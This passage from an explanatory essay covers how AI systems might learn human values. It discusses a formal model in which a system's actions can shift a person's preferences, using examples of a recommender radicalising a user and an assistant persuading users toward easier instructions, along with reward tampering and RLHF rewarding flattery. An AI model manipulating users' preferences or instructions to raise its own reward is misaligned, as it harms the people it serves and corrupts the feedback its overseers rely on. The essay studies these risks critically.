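Part of this disagreement is about the word "critic", which the commenter uses for the circuits that would respond if the heroin arrived and Herd uses for a learned estimate. For the woman in the drug example, a system that copied those circuits would get +80, and one that copied her learned estimate would get −20. But Herd also says that if the likely consequences don't occur to someone, they will decide by the critic's prediction that the heroin will be wonderful. A system that read the woman's critic would then get different answers depending on what she had in mind.

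A system that tried to read values from dopamine would also have no fixed scale for its measurements. Herd notes that an animal's dopamine response to a reward depends on what it has recently received. News of four more food pellets produces a large response if four is the most the animal has had, but only about four-tenths as much if it has recently had ten.

Beren Millidge's *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) ties human values less directly to reward. Millidge, who warns that his account is speculative, argues that people learn ideas such as justice mainly from language and culture, by predicting what others will say and do. The brain then attaches reward to these ideas, and the good or bad feeling spreads to other ideas that often appear with them. He thinks propaganda works this way, by repeatedly pairing a new idea with one people already like.

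This could explain how the woman came to dislike a drug she has never taken, since she has heard the word "drug" linked with bad things all her life. It also raises doubts about whether her reaction deserves much respect. If constant repetition produced it, different slogans might have produced a +20. Language could also mislead a system about what she cares about. People who struggle to put their values into words still have them, and a system that learned mostly from what people say might pick up the slogans that spread best.

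Millidge is optimistic about language models because they learn from the same kind of text as people, and so should form similar concepts of human values. He thinks the harder tasks are getting a model to pursue those concepts and keeping them intact when the model, or someone trying to manipulate it, searches for ways around them.

According to another theory, people may have no single set of values to find. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, summarises work by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who was then a researcher at the center. They describe values as many separate influences on decisions, or "shards", each formed by rewarding events and active only in certain contexts. If seeing a friend smile is rewarding, the thoughts that led to it grow stronger, and a shard for friendship begins to form. The woman's disgust at needles and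 her wish to join in with her friends could be two such shards, and an assistant would learn different things about her in a clinic and at a party.

If values form through reward or through language, they will keep changing as people have new experiences and conversations. Some of those conversations will be with the AI system that is trying to learn their values.

### When the system can change what a person wants

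Carroll and colleagues study this problem with a mathematical model. The standard model of reinforcement learning has one fixed reward function. They add the person's *cognitive state*, θ, which covers everything that affects how she judges events, including her preferences, beliefs and moods. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the world:

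T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ).

T is the probability of the next situation and the next cognitive state, given the present ones and the system's action a. If no single plan is best according to every reward function the person might come to have, someone has to decide which reward function counts.

In one of their examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing lets him return to normal. His opinion of each action depends on which state he is in:

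| | Do nothing | Show conspiracies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bob as he is now | +10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

Suppose the system will act three times. It could score its actions by Bob's initial preferences, by the preferences he has at each moment, or by the ones he ends up with:

| Whose preferences count | Do nothing three times | Show conspiracies three times | Better plan |
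| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bob's initial ones | 30 | −300 | Do nothing |
| Those he has at each moment | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Show conspiracies |
| His final ones | 30 | 300 | Show conspiracies |

Scoring by Bob's preferences at each moment corresponds to the first of the two sums in Everitt and colleagues' work on reward tampering, and scoring by his initial preferences corresponds to the second. The agent in that work could tamper with its own reward function, whereas the system here tampers with Bob's.

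Carroll and colleagues argue that current methods already involve these choices, although designers rarely make them explicitly. A recommender system that adds up clicks relies on the user's preferences at each moment. RLHF for language models resembles the final standard, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded or flattered them. Hindsight feedback, which people give later still, helps them notice bad advice but doesn't stop the advice from changing what they count as bad.

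Bob's initial preferences can also be a poor guide to his good, even though they seem like the safe choice. If he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, a system that follows them will keep him one and will try to win him back if he changes his mind. A therapy chatbot trained on a patient's preferences at the start of treatment might encourage the unhealthy thinking he came to overcome.

In another example, adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but once he becomes one he will dislike it, with a reward of −10 for every step that follows. A system that serves his initial preferences would still keep encouraging him to become a poet.

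Carroll and colleagues also consider five other standards. In Bob's case, four of them recommend doing nothing:

- The system could use the preferences Bob would have had at each moment if it had never acted.
- It could use his preferences at each moment, but only choose plans that leave those preferences to develop as they would have without it.
- It could look only one step ahead. It would then leave Bob alone now, but would keep showing him conspiracies if he already believed them.
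- It could act only if every reward function he might come to have rates the result at least as highly as doing nothing. If several plans pass, it picks one that no other plan beats for some of these reward functions without losing for others.

The remaining standard uses whichever preferences the designers consider correct, such as his idealised ones, so its recommendation depends on their choice.

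Leaving Bob alone seems right, but Carroll and colleagues give another example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or do nothing. While she is tired, she rates a nudge at −100. Once she has exercised, she feels energetic and rates it at +100, even for times when she is tired. Under the four standards that protect Bob, the trainer would do nothing. Many people would want the system to treat Diana differently from Bob, but the numbers give no basis for doing so.

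The difference may come from facts the model leaves out. Bob's later enthusiasm depends on false beliefs, while Diana's may come from remembering how exercise feels. A designer could have the system judge everything as the person would if her beliefs were correct. Carroll and colleagues mention this possibility but point out that it is still a choice about which preferences deserve respect. This approach also wouldn't settle the drug case, since the woman could know all the relevant facts and still react differently before and after taking the drug.

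Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem either. If it plans only two actions ahead, it will leave Bob alone, because showing him conspiracies scores −100 + 100 = 0 by his preferences at each moment, while doing nothing scores 20. If it plans three actions ahead, it will influence him. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for irreversible changes. A system that uses a person's preferences at each moment will bring about such a change if it plans far enough ahead and her average reward afterward is higher than any she could get without the change. But a system that plans only one step ahead may resort to clickbait, because it doesn't account for the trust it will lose later.

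They conclude that all eight standards either risk harmful influence or make the system so cautious that it often does nothing. Their examples are deliberately simple, and they assume the system already knows every reward function a person might have. In practice it would have to learn these, and even if it learned them perfectly, choosing among them would still be difficult.

### Should preferences be the target at all?

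Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the underlying problem is treating preferences as the basic thing to satisfy. People derive many of their preferences from reasons and values, and a system that learns only the resulting rankings loses the reasons. Sotala gives an example from American law, which traditionally held that landowners controlled the air above their land to an indefinite height. After the invention of aeroplanes, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the change in 1946. A system that had learned only that people preferred unlimited ownership could not have inferred that owners would lose little under the new rule and travellers would gain a great deal.

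They also argue that some preferences are incomplete. Someone choosing between two careers may consider neither better, but not consider them equal either, because the careers offer things she can't measure on one scale. A single reward function has to give one career a higher value or give both the same value. And the standard theory of rational choice covers how an agent should satisfy preferences, but not which preferences are acceptable.

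Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't object to using learned rewards for tasks like buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade one value against another, such as quality against cost. The danger comes when a single system works across many parts of someone's life. If it earns reward R(s, c) for situation s under instruction c and tries to maximise the total over all the instructions it receives, it has an incentive to persuade the user to give it easier instructions.

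They suggest building systems that have preferences about how to carry out each instruction but no preference between one series of instructions and another. Such a system would try to do each job well without caring which jobs it got. They admit that nobody yet knows how to do this at scale.

"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social roles, such as the role of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone affected should help negotiate those standards. On a plausible version, the woman's assistant would answer her questions about the drug accurately and respect her refusal without trying to change her mind. It could do this without deciding whether the −20 or the +80 is the better measure of her good.

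An advantage of negotiating a standard is that people who disagree about wellbeing may still agree that an assistant shouldn't manipulate anyone. But if the standard requires the assistant to act in a person's interests, we still have to decide how to judge those interests. Negotiation could also go badly for people with unusual tastes, since the majority might settle on a standard under which those tastes count as mistakes.

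Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that AI systems could manage acceptable compromises, because people often help one another well without a theory of whose preferences count. In their example, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget what she said and order fast food. A human assistant might remind her of her earlier request and then place the order, whereas a residential clinic she had paid to control her diet could reasonably refuse.
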